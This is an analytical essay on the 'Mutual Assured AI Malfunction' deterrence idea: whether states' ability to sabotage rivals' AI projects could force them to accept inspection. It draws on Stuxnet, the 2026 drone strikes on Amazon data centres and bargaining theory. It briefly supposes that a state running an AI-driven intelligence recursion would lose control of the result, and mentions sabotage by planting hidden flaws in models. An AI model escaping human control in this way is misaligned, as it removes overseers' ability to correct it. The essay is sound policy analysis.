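# Why states might open their AI projects to rivals under threat of sabotage

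## What is the argument that a threat of sabotage could make states open their AI projects?

An AI project is an effort by a company or government to build more capable AI systems. The biggest projects need tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house and cool them, a great deal of electricity, and researchers to write the code. Most of the money goes on compute, the computing capacity that the chips provide. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model.

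*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that states could, and under some conditions would, sabotage rivals' AI projects. It also argues that a state that can credibly threaten a rival's project can use the threat to demand a look inside it, a point that got less attention than the sabotage itself. All three writers are Americans involved in both technology and security policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

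### Why a state might fear a rival's project

The fear centres on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could speed up all its weapons research at once. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance that could follow. In the lesser one, the state could subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. If the state could also locate its adversaries' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike, their nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to impose its will on all others and to keep that position.

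Hendrycks and his co-authors think one especially dangerous way to gain such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times and working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They also think that a state attempting this at full speed, with the safeguards available in 2025, would probably lose control of the result.

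If a state builds superintelligence, its rivals are at risk whether or not it keeps control of the technology. The Center for AI Safety argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that such a state may threaten its rivals if it keeps control, and may endanger everyone if it loses control.

It's far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike below disastrous levels, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions. But a government can act on a fear that turns out to be wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to states' expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

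Experts disagree widely about how likely such a fear is to lead to a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of expert opinion. In the precedents that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite, people contemplated an attack but none followed. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

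Companies, not governments, run the leading American projects, but that may matter less to a foreign government than one would think. The US government can buy what the companies make, and rivals may believe the ties are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently connected AlphaGo with American state power, even though DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that made the Go-playing program, is based in Britain.

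### Deterrence by stopping the project

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if any state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage, and because every state expects this, none tries. The paper's term for this sabotage is a "maiming attack", which covers everything from covert interference with a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

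*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. The abstract says MAIM describes the present situation of the AI superpowers, while an appendix says it "may soon exist". The appendix also denies that the paper advocates attacks. In the podcast interview that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks was more modest. He said he was describing where the world might get to, and he did not claim that Chinese officials were thinking this way. The modest version seems the right one to use, since deterrence requires both sides to know about it.

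The name MAIM is a play on Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from striking because the other could strike back. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM the saboteur acts before the rival's project succeeds, and the threat can deter even if nobody learns who carried out the sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

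Strategists would call this deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, explains that this kind of threat works by convincing a state that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment works by making a state worse off even if the project succeeds. MAIM starts to involve punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI.

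A nuclear attack is a clear redline, an act that a state has said or implied would provoke it to respond. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* counts that clarity among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. Under MAIM, the trigger is a state's judgement about what a rival's project is about to become. The same building full of chips might be answering customers' questions or running an intelligence recursion. Openness matters to the argument because it could help a government that is deciding whether to attack tell which.

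### The claim about leverage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly that "the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures", such as inspection, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether an attack is justified. Transparency here means information about an AI project that its own state gives a rival or lets a rival collect, not information that spies steal.

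When the paper came out, Hendrycks again described the ability to maim a project as the leverage. He added that states might agree to inspections far more readily if an AI system carried them out and reported only whether the project complied.

A second passage in the paper describes a somewhat different mechanism, in which threatened states open up without anyone demanding it. During the standoff, states that want the benefits of more capable AI have a reason to become more open, because openness lowers the risk that someone will attack them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests that if the leading state could give rivals a believable guarantee that its AI development will not threaten their security, it could remove their incentive to attack in self-defence and still keep most of the benefits of the technology.

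A state that would have opened its AI project unprompted might refuse to do so under an ultimatum, because giving in to threats invites more of them. In both cases, though, the state weighs what it would lose by opening the project against the risk of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the strongest claim for the threat. They write that states will not rush to adopt verification "without a strong cause", which deterrence is supposed to supply. Verification here means checks by a rival or a third party that what a state declares about its AI projects is true.

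### Knowing where the chips are, and knowing what they do

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a kind of openness that does not depend on a threat. They want states to track every high-end AI chip through sales licences, records of each resale, inspections and tamper-evident cameras in data centres, to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states. No great power gains if such groups get AI that helps them make a bioweapon, so each has reason to track its chips and to want the others to do the same. The analogy is with fissile material. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium out of self-interest, and it still wants Russia to know where its material is.

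That seems broadly right, but it does little to open an AI project. Russia can count its uranium without showing its records to the United States, and China can do the same with its chips. Even a complete inventory shows where the chips are but little about how they are used, so a data centre can pass every check for smuggling while it trains the model that a rival fears.

Transparency about what a project is doing is a much bigger demand than accounting for chips. It involves research plans, methods and the purpose of particular training runs, which a state or company would normally guard from competitors. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states reveal this kind of information. Successful chip accounting would be weak evidence that the threat works, since states have reason to do it anyway.

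### The argument in steps

Neither the 2025 paper nor the later reply to critics sets out the full argument about openness. A full reconstruction needs seven steps, and some are better supported than others.

1. States can disrupt each other's AI projects, and know it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this at length, pointing to lax security at AI companies and to data centres that are too large to hide or bury cheaply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that some states could not carry out such sabotage, or could not do enough damage with it.

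2. A state that cannot tell what a rival's project is doing is likelier to attack it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) supplies the fullest reasoning. A government that attacks a harmless project has started a crisis; a government that overlooks a real bid for dominance may have lost everything. On murky evidence, attacking can look like the smaller mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or miscalculated escalation. MIRI notes that deep uncertainty might also make leaders cautious, so this step is an argued one but hardly settled.

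3. Disclosure makes an attack less likely. The support here is mostly a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. The step also carries a condition that is easy to miss: it holds for projects that look harmless once a rival has seen them. A state that opened up a recursion in progress would be handing its rival the justification for an attack.

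4. Disclosure costs less than the attack it averts. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely assume this. The nearest they come to an argument is the claim that no company can keep secrets from a superpower without crippling itself, which would mean that openness gives away little that spies don't already have.

5. The rival can check what it is told. They argue for this in part, and call their main proposal, inspection by AI systems, "speculative but increasingly plausible". Elsewhere in the paper they dismiss a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it. Their answer is that a moratorium also lacks the threat of force, which is true, but force does not produce an instrument for checking.

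6. A state that complies is left alone. This calls for an assurance, a believable promise that a state which meets a demand will not be attacked anyway, and it is the step with the least behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that states cannot trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that they never consider whether a state could build such trust deliberately. A promise not to sabotage is a smaller one, but someone still has to explain why a frightened rival would believe it.

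7. The bargain survives technical change. *Against racing to AGI* expects better hardware and algorithms to make any deterrence regime temporary. Faster progress could also shrink the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which a rival can no longer answer it. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim less than permanence. They want the standoff to last some years, until states can agree on a slow recursion under joint supervision.

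The weak security that makes sabotage easy also undermines the second step, in which a state cannot tell what its rival's project is doing. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. If that is so, sabotage is easy and the United States would lose little secrecy by opening its projects, but China can already see what those projects are doing and has little reason to demand inspections. The argument works best when spies learn enough to sabotage a project but not enough to judge what it is doing.

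MIRI sees a circular problem in this argument. To get transparency, a state has to threaten to attack if its rival crosses some redline, but without transparency it may be unable to tell whether the rival has crossed it. As a possible solution, MIRI considers threats against other assets, including ones unrelated to AI, but says this approach appears to be unprecedented and needs further research.

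A state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project if the rival refuses demands for transparency. This would avoid the circularity because, unlike a training run, a refusal is easy to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing this when they say that a rival gives ample confirmation of belligerent intent if it hardens its project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency. But the state would then be threatening to attack a rival for keeping secrets, and a rival with a harmless project may have commercial and military reasons to keep them.

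## How far can one state disrupt another's AI project?

A threat to sabotage a rival that refuses inspection is only as strong as the damage the sabotage could do. The damage need not be permanent. If the rival is a few months ahead, a delay of a few months may be enough to stop it from turning its lead into dominance. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025.

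Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), also uses six months as the threshold for a successful sabotage campaign. Delaney gives a 60% probability that China would delay American AI development by at least that long if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He multiplies this by a 70% chance that China will come to expect this and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which gives about 25% overall. The 60% for successful sabotage combines China's ability to cause the delay with its willingness to try. Delaney's doubts are mostly about willingness, so the estimate is of little use for judging ability.

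A state that only wants to inspect a rival's AI project may not need to threaten six months of delay. The threat of losing one month of work could be enough to persuade the rival to admit inspectors, if admitting them has few drawbacks.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange hostile acts on a five-rung escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack on data centres or their power plants, and broader hostilities. They want rival states to discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They don't say how long each kind of attack would set a project back, so any estimate of the delay is partly guesswork.

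Espionage causes no delay by itself, and the victim may never notice it. States spy on each other all the time, so the risk of escalation is low. Stealing a model's weights is harder to classify, because it leaves the victim's project intact but shrinks its lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors class it as covert sabotage. The theft may be of limited help to the thief. Delaney points out that a state short of chips might fail to keep up even with the same model.

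Covert sabotage means degrading a project so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. Large training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this would hide many attacks. The delay depends mostly on how long the interference goes unnoticed. Developers who keep earlier copies of a model can return to the last sound one, so sabotage caught early might set them back days or weeks. If they discover it only at the end of a long run, they could lose months. Distrust might outlast the damage. Delaney suggests that China could make the US military reluctant to rely on American models by planting hidden flaws in them, or merely by claiming to have done so.

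Anonymity is less useful to a state that wants transparency than to one that only wants to slow its rival down. Untraceable sabotage can still deter, but a state has to identify itself to demand inspections. If it backs that demand with a threat, it will be the obvious suspect when the project next fails.

An overt cyberattack disables a data centre or its power supply, or destroys code, and the victim knows at once that something is wrong. If the chips survive and the developers have copies of their work elsewhere, recovery might take weeks. Damaged equipment would take longer to replace. The danger is that the victim might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even an attack that killed nobody could carry a nuclear risk.

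The delay from a physical attack is a little easier to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as a standard one, which adds several years. This implies that a standard data centre takes very roughly one to two years, so a project that lost its main site might be set back about a year unless it had spare capacity elsewhere. The attack would be impossible to hide, and the victim could mistake it for a nuclear strike. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile it could fire at the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear.

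Broader hostilities include attacks on many data centres at once and threats to assets unrelated to AI. These could set AI development back by years, but the attacker would risk a general war, possibly a nuclear one. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to the risk of such a war.

A state could probably delay a rival's AI project by weeks or months at modest risk, but delaying it by a year or more would probably mean risking war. Even a few months could matter against a rival with a six-month lead, but the attacker might have to repeat the sabotage, and the defender could learn from each attempt.

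### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, malicious software that apparently targeted Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, and hid the problem from the operators. Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so the case shows that isolation alone doesn't keep a determined state out.

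The physical damage was limited. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out from international inspectors' quarterly reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. These centrifuges normally broke at rates of up to 10% a year, so Iran lost in a few months roughly what it might lose in a bad year. They thought Stuxnet a natural suspect but could not rule out faulty manufacturing as the cause.

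Output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, but it was still far below what the plant was designed to produce, and it might have been higher without the sabotage. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet failed if its purpose was to destroy every centrifuge, but that it may have worked for a while if the purpose was a limited setback that was hard to detect.

Analysts disagree about how long Stuxnet set Iran back. In a follow-up report covered by the newspaper Dawn, Albright's institute judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The losses may still have mattered because, according to the Iran Times account of the same report, Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, so it could not keep replacing broken ones indefinitely. Jon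 Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, thought Stuxnet had caused "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment at best. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to Albright's institute.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives her reasons: the Iranians became more careful about protecting their facilities, and the outside world believed the programme had suffered a major setback, which let Iran carry on quietly.

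The estimates therefore run from no measurable setback to a delay of some months in one part of the programme. They are hard to apply to AI. An AI project can restore a model from a copy, but a nuclear programme can't do the same with a broken centrifuge, which suggests that sabotage would do less lasting harm to AI. But a delay of some months, which hardly matters to a nuclear programme that runs for decades, might erase the leading AI project's whole advantage.

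Lindsay also concluded more generally that the complexity of building such a weapon makes cyber offence harder, and defence more feasible, than people tend to assume. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly observes that there have been few cyberattacks with a very large impact even in more recent wars involving leading cyber powers, and that severe damage to a chosen target seems difficult to cause. This record does not support the claim that states can reliably cripple a rival's AI project through cyberattacks.

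### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during a war that had begun with a major American and Israeli assault on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon confirmed this, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage". Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's facilities. It also cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, which judged that no military had verifiably attacked a giant cloud provider before.

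The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. Cloud companies keep zones separate so that customers can carry on if one fails, but this is little help when an attacker hits two at once. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counts roughly 60 disrupted services, and Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes effects on banking and payments. An attack on a data centre that serves many customers therefore harms people who have nothing to do with AI development. Out of a related worry, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large AI data centres far from cities.

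The strikes show that a middling military power can reach and disable data centres, which are fixed targets, and that repairing physical damage isn't quick. They provide much less evidence about MAIM, because the targets were general cloud facilities close to Iran and the attacker was already at war. A peacetime strike on a training site deep inside a nuclear-armed state would be a very different decision.

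### Can a project protect itself?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state could not shield a major project at an acceptable price. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the largest supercomputers underground would be a separate engineering problem. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the site during construction.

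Hendrycks and Khoja think it would also be hard to keep a superpower's spies out of an AI company. Doing so could take years of extreme focus, and the company would lose many of its best people and have to move the rest of its staff somewhere isolated. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, they say. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

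These are mostly reasons why full protection is expensive, but a project may not need it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would succeed reliably, because a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training to another site, or spread it across many. A model is also a file, so if copies are stored in several places, destroying one building doesn't destroy the model. However, an intelligence recursion would require running thousands of copies at once, which still takes a great many chips.

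In his later review, Delaney answers some of these doubts himself, writing that computing capacity is still very centralised and that defending it would take the United States time, effort and money while China catches up. That is a good reply for now, but a weaker one for a project that has planned ahead. If a company could train its models across five distant campuses, an attacker would have to hit several of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues put a large-scale attack on many data centres at the top of the ladder, under broader hostilities. Dispersal may not make a project safe, but disrupting it could then require something close to a war rather than a limited strike.

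States also partly choose how vulnerable their AI projects are. For readers who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney lists measures that would keep projects exposed, such as not building the highest level of cybersecurity. For those who prefer the race, he instead lists hardened data centres, distributed training and a public commitment to severe retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, an agreement that would hardly be needed if fortification could not work.

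### States with little AI to lose

The word "mutual" in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction suggests that each side could do the other equal damage. The United States and China might come close to that, but Russia would not. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The victim of such sabotage would achieve little by retaliating in kind, because Russia would have few AI projects worth disrupting.

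The victim could still retaliate with sanctions, cyberattacks on other targets or military force. But that would spread the dispute beyond AI, which a ladder of limited sabotage is meant to prevent. Worse still, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Iran's strikes on Amazon are a rough example of such disruption. Iran is not a leading AI power, yet it damaged infrastructure that the American company depends on. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran also threatened other data centres across the region. Iran had no comparable cloud industry for the United States to threaten in return.

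A bargain over transparency is also harder to reach when states' AI projects are unequal. China could offer to open its own projects in exchange for access to American ones. A state with no advanced projects could offer only to refrain from sabotage in exchange for American secrets. If several such states made the same demand, giving in to one would not remove the threat from the others.

A state that lacks AI projects may still have other capabilities. Russia, for example, can threaten much that Iran cannot. But Lindsay read Stuxnet as evidence that cyber capabilities slightly favour stronger states over weaker ones. If so, some of the states with the least AI to lose would also find limited, precise sabotage hardest and would have to rely on cruder threats.

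### Threats that work only while they are secret

To use sabotage as leverage, a state has to convince its rival that it can carry out the sabotage. This is easy with missiles, which still work after the rival has learned about them. It's much harder with a cyberattack that depends on a flaw the rival doesn't know about, since the rival can fix the flaw once it finds out.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe this problem for secret military capabilities in general. A government that hides such a capability gets no deterrence from it. If it claims to have one without proof, its adversary may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, the adversary may develop a countermeasure. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed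 the secret to the Soviets, who did make their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

Revealing a capability is sometimes better than keeping it secret. Green and Long suggest that a government consider whether it could replace the capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method wasn't unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the slow Soviet bureaucracy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's longer treatment of the subject, likewise finds that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

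By that test, a single secret way into an AI company is a bad thing to reveal. The company employs skilled programmers, who could probably fix the vulnerability faster than the Soviet Union could rebuild its submarines. A state with many independent ways in is better placed, since it can reveal one to show what it can do and keep the others secret. But the rival would then have to believe that the others exist without having seen them.

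A government can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long give the example of stealth aircraft. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets see that the aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. Holmes (2020), reviewing *Conceal or Reveal?* in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a state has options between total secrecy and full disclosure. A small, unexplained disruption of a training run might show a rival that its project is vulnerable without revealing the method. But the rival would investigate, and it would have strong reason to keep searching until it found the cause.

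Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that no demonstration is necessary because everyone already knows that AI companies are easy to break into. That would support a general fear of sabotage, but such a fear may not be enough to make a government open its most valuable projects when it could put the same effort into fixing its security.

### If only missiles are left

Better security would also weaken the cyber threat, without requiring states to reveal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the largest projects, perhaps with government backing, to have much higher security standards than today's companies. Such projects may be able to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. Tighter physical security and AI-assisted surveillance could also make it harder for rivals to use insiders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if all this worked, deterrence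 would rest solely on the threat of missile strikes, "a dangerously unstable situation".

They add that this can happen without perfect defences. It is enough for one important rival to lose its cyber options, or to become unable to do enough damage with them to stop a project it fears. In their example, a state has begun to hide its most advanced work. A rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it to uphold deterrence, risking nuclear war.

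AI will help attackers too, and Wildeford and Delaney think that large advances in either cyber offence or cyber defence could change how much one state can disrupt another's project. But the state with the most capable AI would presumably have the best automated defences. Its rivals would be attacking with weaker systems, so they might lose the ability to sabotage its project at about the time they most wanted to.

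Losing the cyber options would weaken a demand for transparency even more than it would weaken deterrence. A state might believe that its rival would fire missiles to stop an imminent bid for dominance, but it would be much less likely to believe that the rival would start a war to punish it for refusing inspections.

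## When does a threatened state gain by showing its rival what it is doing?

A state gains by opening its AI project if its rival is worried enough to attack but would hold back after inspecting it. If the rival isn't that worried, the state gives up secrets for nothing. If the rival is already convinced of the danger, or would feel threatened even by an honestly run project, it may attack no matter what the inspectors report. Political scientists have studied both problems for decades, mostly for nuclear and conventional weapons.

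### Wars that information can prevent

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why states might still fail to settle. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, where both can see the settlement but at least one can't trust the other to keep to it later.

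Better information helps prevent wars caused by private information, but not wars caused by a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to keep a promise. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state would win 60% of the time if it fought today but only 20% of the time next year, so fighting is worth 50 to it today and 10 next year. The rising state may sincerely promise to hand over 50 next year, but by then it will need to offer only 10 to avoid a war. Unless the rising state can hand over enough today, the declining state does better to fight now.

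If a government mistakes a rival's harmless AI project for a bid for dominance, it has an information problem, which an inspection could solve. If the project really is about to produce a decisive strategic advantage, there is a commitment problem. The state that owns the project may have no aggressive plans, and its rival may even believe this, but nobody knows what the next government will want. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They also describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that would restrain a government today stops mattering once AI has made the country far stronger. For example, a financial penalty that looks enormous now might look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom.

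The two kinds of conflict overlap, because states often choose whether power will shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment rather than unplanned economic growth. In their model, peace holds if everyone can see the decision to invest, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. They apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

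This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that openness prevents attacks, but it depends on the shift being a choice. An intelligence recursion would be a choice, since somebody has to start it, and a rival could threaten to attack if they did. Ordinary commercial progress in AI looks more like economic growth. A company improves its models a little every few months and may never make a distinct decision to become dangerous. If a state can become dominant that way, a rival could watch every step and still face the choice that Powell describes.

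Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike on a nuclear power would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that nobody could test the whole plan in advance. North Korea's economy is minuscule next to America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would not give a state a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, in the classical sense of taking territory. A worried state could also use decoys, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously, or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

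In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. I think both points are right, and together they suggest an alternative to opening data centres. A state could try to convince its rival that the rival's nuclear deterrent will survive, and it could do this while revealing much less about its AI projects. That won't help if the rival fears economic or political domination rather than a disarming strike.

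Sarah Kreps makes the case most favourable to openness. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The collection's editors leave open whether competitive pressure would also make transparency less likely. That possibility seems to me a bigger difficulty for Kreps's view than Brundage's objection.

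Patell and Guest note that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Reassuring the adversary somewhat on any of these points might be enough to keep it from attacking, so an inspection doesn't have to remove every doubt.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. They aren't estimates of how likely anyone is to attack.

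Suppose a rival is deciding whether to sabotage a project in another state, which we can call the host. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the project being a bid for dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the rival's loss if the bid succeeded, and k the cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation. The rival attacks if

p × s × L > k.

The left-hand side is the loss the rival expects to avert by attacking. With s = 0.8, L = 100 and k = 20, the rival attacks if p is above 0.25. It would therefore attack even if it thought the project had only a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

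Now suppose p = 0.4, so the rival would attack. Before it does, the host lets in inspectors who catch 70% of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Of 100 such projects, 40 would be dangerous and 60 harmless. The inspectors would flag 28 of the dangerous ones and 3 of the harmless ones. The other 69 would get a clean report, including 12 dangerous ones. A clean report therefore lowers p from 0.4 to about 0.17, and the rival holds back. A flag raises p to about 0.9, and the rival attacks.

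Inspectors need to catch at least about 53% of dangerous projects for a clean report to prevent an attack. If they caught only half, a clean report would leave p, the rival's probability that the project is dangerous, at about 0.26, and the rival would still attack. A host with a harmless project would then lose both its secrets and its project.

Suppose a harmless host's project is worth 50 to it. If the host refuses inspection, the rival attacks and succeeds 80% of the time, so the host can expect to keep 10. If it accepts, it faces a 5% chance of a false alarm followed by an attack, which reduces the project's expected value by 2, to 48. The host should therefore accept inspection if it would lose less than 38 from disclosure, counting both lost trade secrets and any help the disclosure gives to an attacker.

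Disclosure looks very attractive here because the alternative is an almost certain attack. If p were 0.2, the rival would leave the host alone anyway. An inspection would expose a harmless host's secrets and carry a 5% risk of a false alarm. That false alarm would raise p to about 0.78 and provoke an attack. If p were 0.7, the inspectors would need to catch about 86% of dangerous projects for a clean report to prevent an attack. With the original inspectors, who catch 70%, a clean report can prevent an attack only if p starts between 0.25 and about 0.51.

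The host would therefore have to judge how suspicious its rival is, which it can't observe directly. If it waits for clear signs of an imminent attack, p may already be too high for an inspection to help.

The rival also takes a risk by relying on inspection:

| Out of 100 projects, with p = 0.4 | Rival attacks all of them | Rival attacks only flagged projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 100 | 31 |
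| Attacks on harmless projects | 60 | 3 |
| Successful bids for dominance | 8 | about 18 |
| Rival's average loss per project | 28 | about 24 |

Inspection prevents more than two-thirds of the attacks, but it also more than doubles the number of successful bids for dominance, because some dangerous projects pass. The rival is still slightly better off, because attacking brings heavy losses. A government that cared hardly at all about those losses, and almost entirely about preventing another state's dominance, would prefer to attack every project. The increase in successful bids seems like an important limit on what transparency can achieve with inspectors of this quality.

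### Other ways to avoid an attack

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. The host state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. Transparency and technology sharing are both forms of reassurance.

In the example, a host that hardened its project until sabotage worked only half the time would raise the rival's threshold from 0.25 to 0.4. A threat of retaliation that doubled what the rival loses by attacking would raise it to 0.5. Either would stop the attack at p = 0.4 without revealing secrets. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy similar to hardening, meant to deter conflict by making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient.

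The rival knows that a host with something to hide would find these options just as useful. If hardening makes the rival more suspicious, p might rise faster than the threshold does. Disclosure's main advantage is that it is the only one of these measures that works better for a harmless host than for a dangerous one. But a host that can easily protect its project in other ways has much less reason to accept large losses from disclosure, whatever its intentions.

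### Why a guilty state might let inspectors in

If refusing an inspection means certain attack, a guilty state, meaning one whose project really is a bid for dominance, may do better by letting the inspectors in and hoping they miss something. Agreeing to an inspection is therefore not in itself evidence of innocence, as it would be if guilty states always refused.

Suppose the bid is worth 200 to the guilty state, four times what the harmless project was worth to its host. If the state refuses inspection, the rival attacks, and the state can expect to keep a fifth of that value, or 40. If it accepts, it has a 30% chance of passing, and even if the inspectors catch it, the attack may fail. Its expected value is then 88, minus whatever it loses through disclosure. It should therefore accept inspection if that loss is below 48. The harmless host had less to gain, so it would accept only if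 its loss were below 38.

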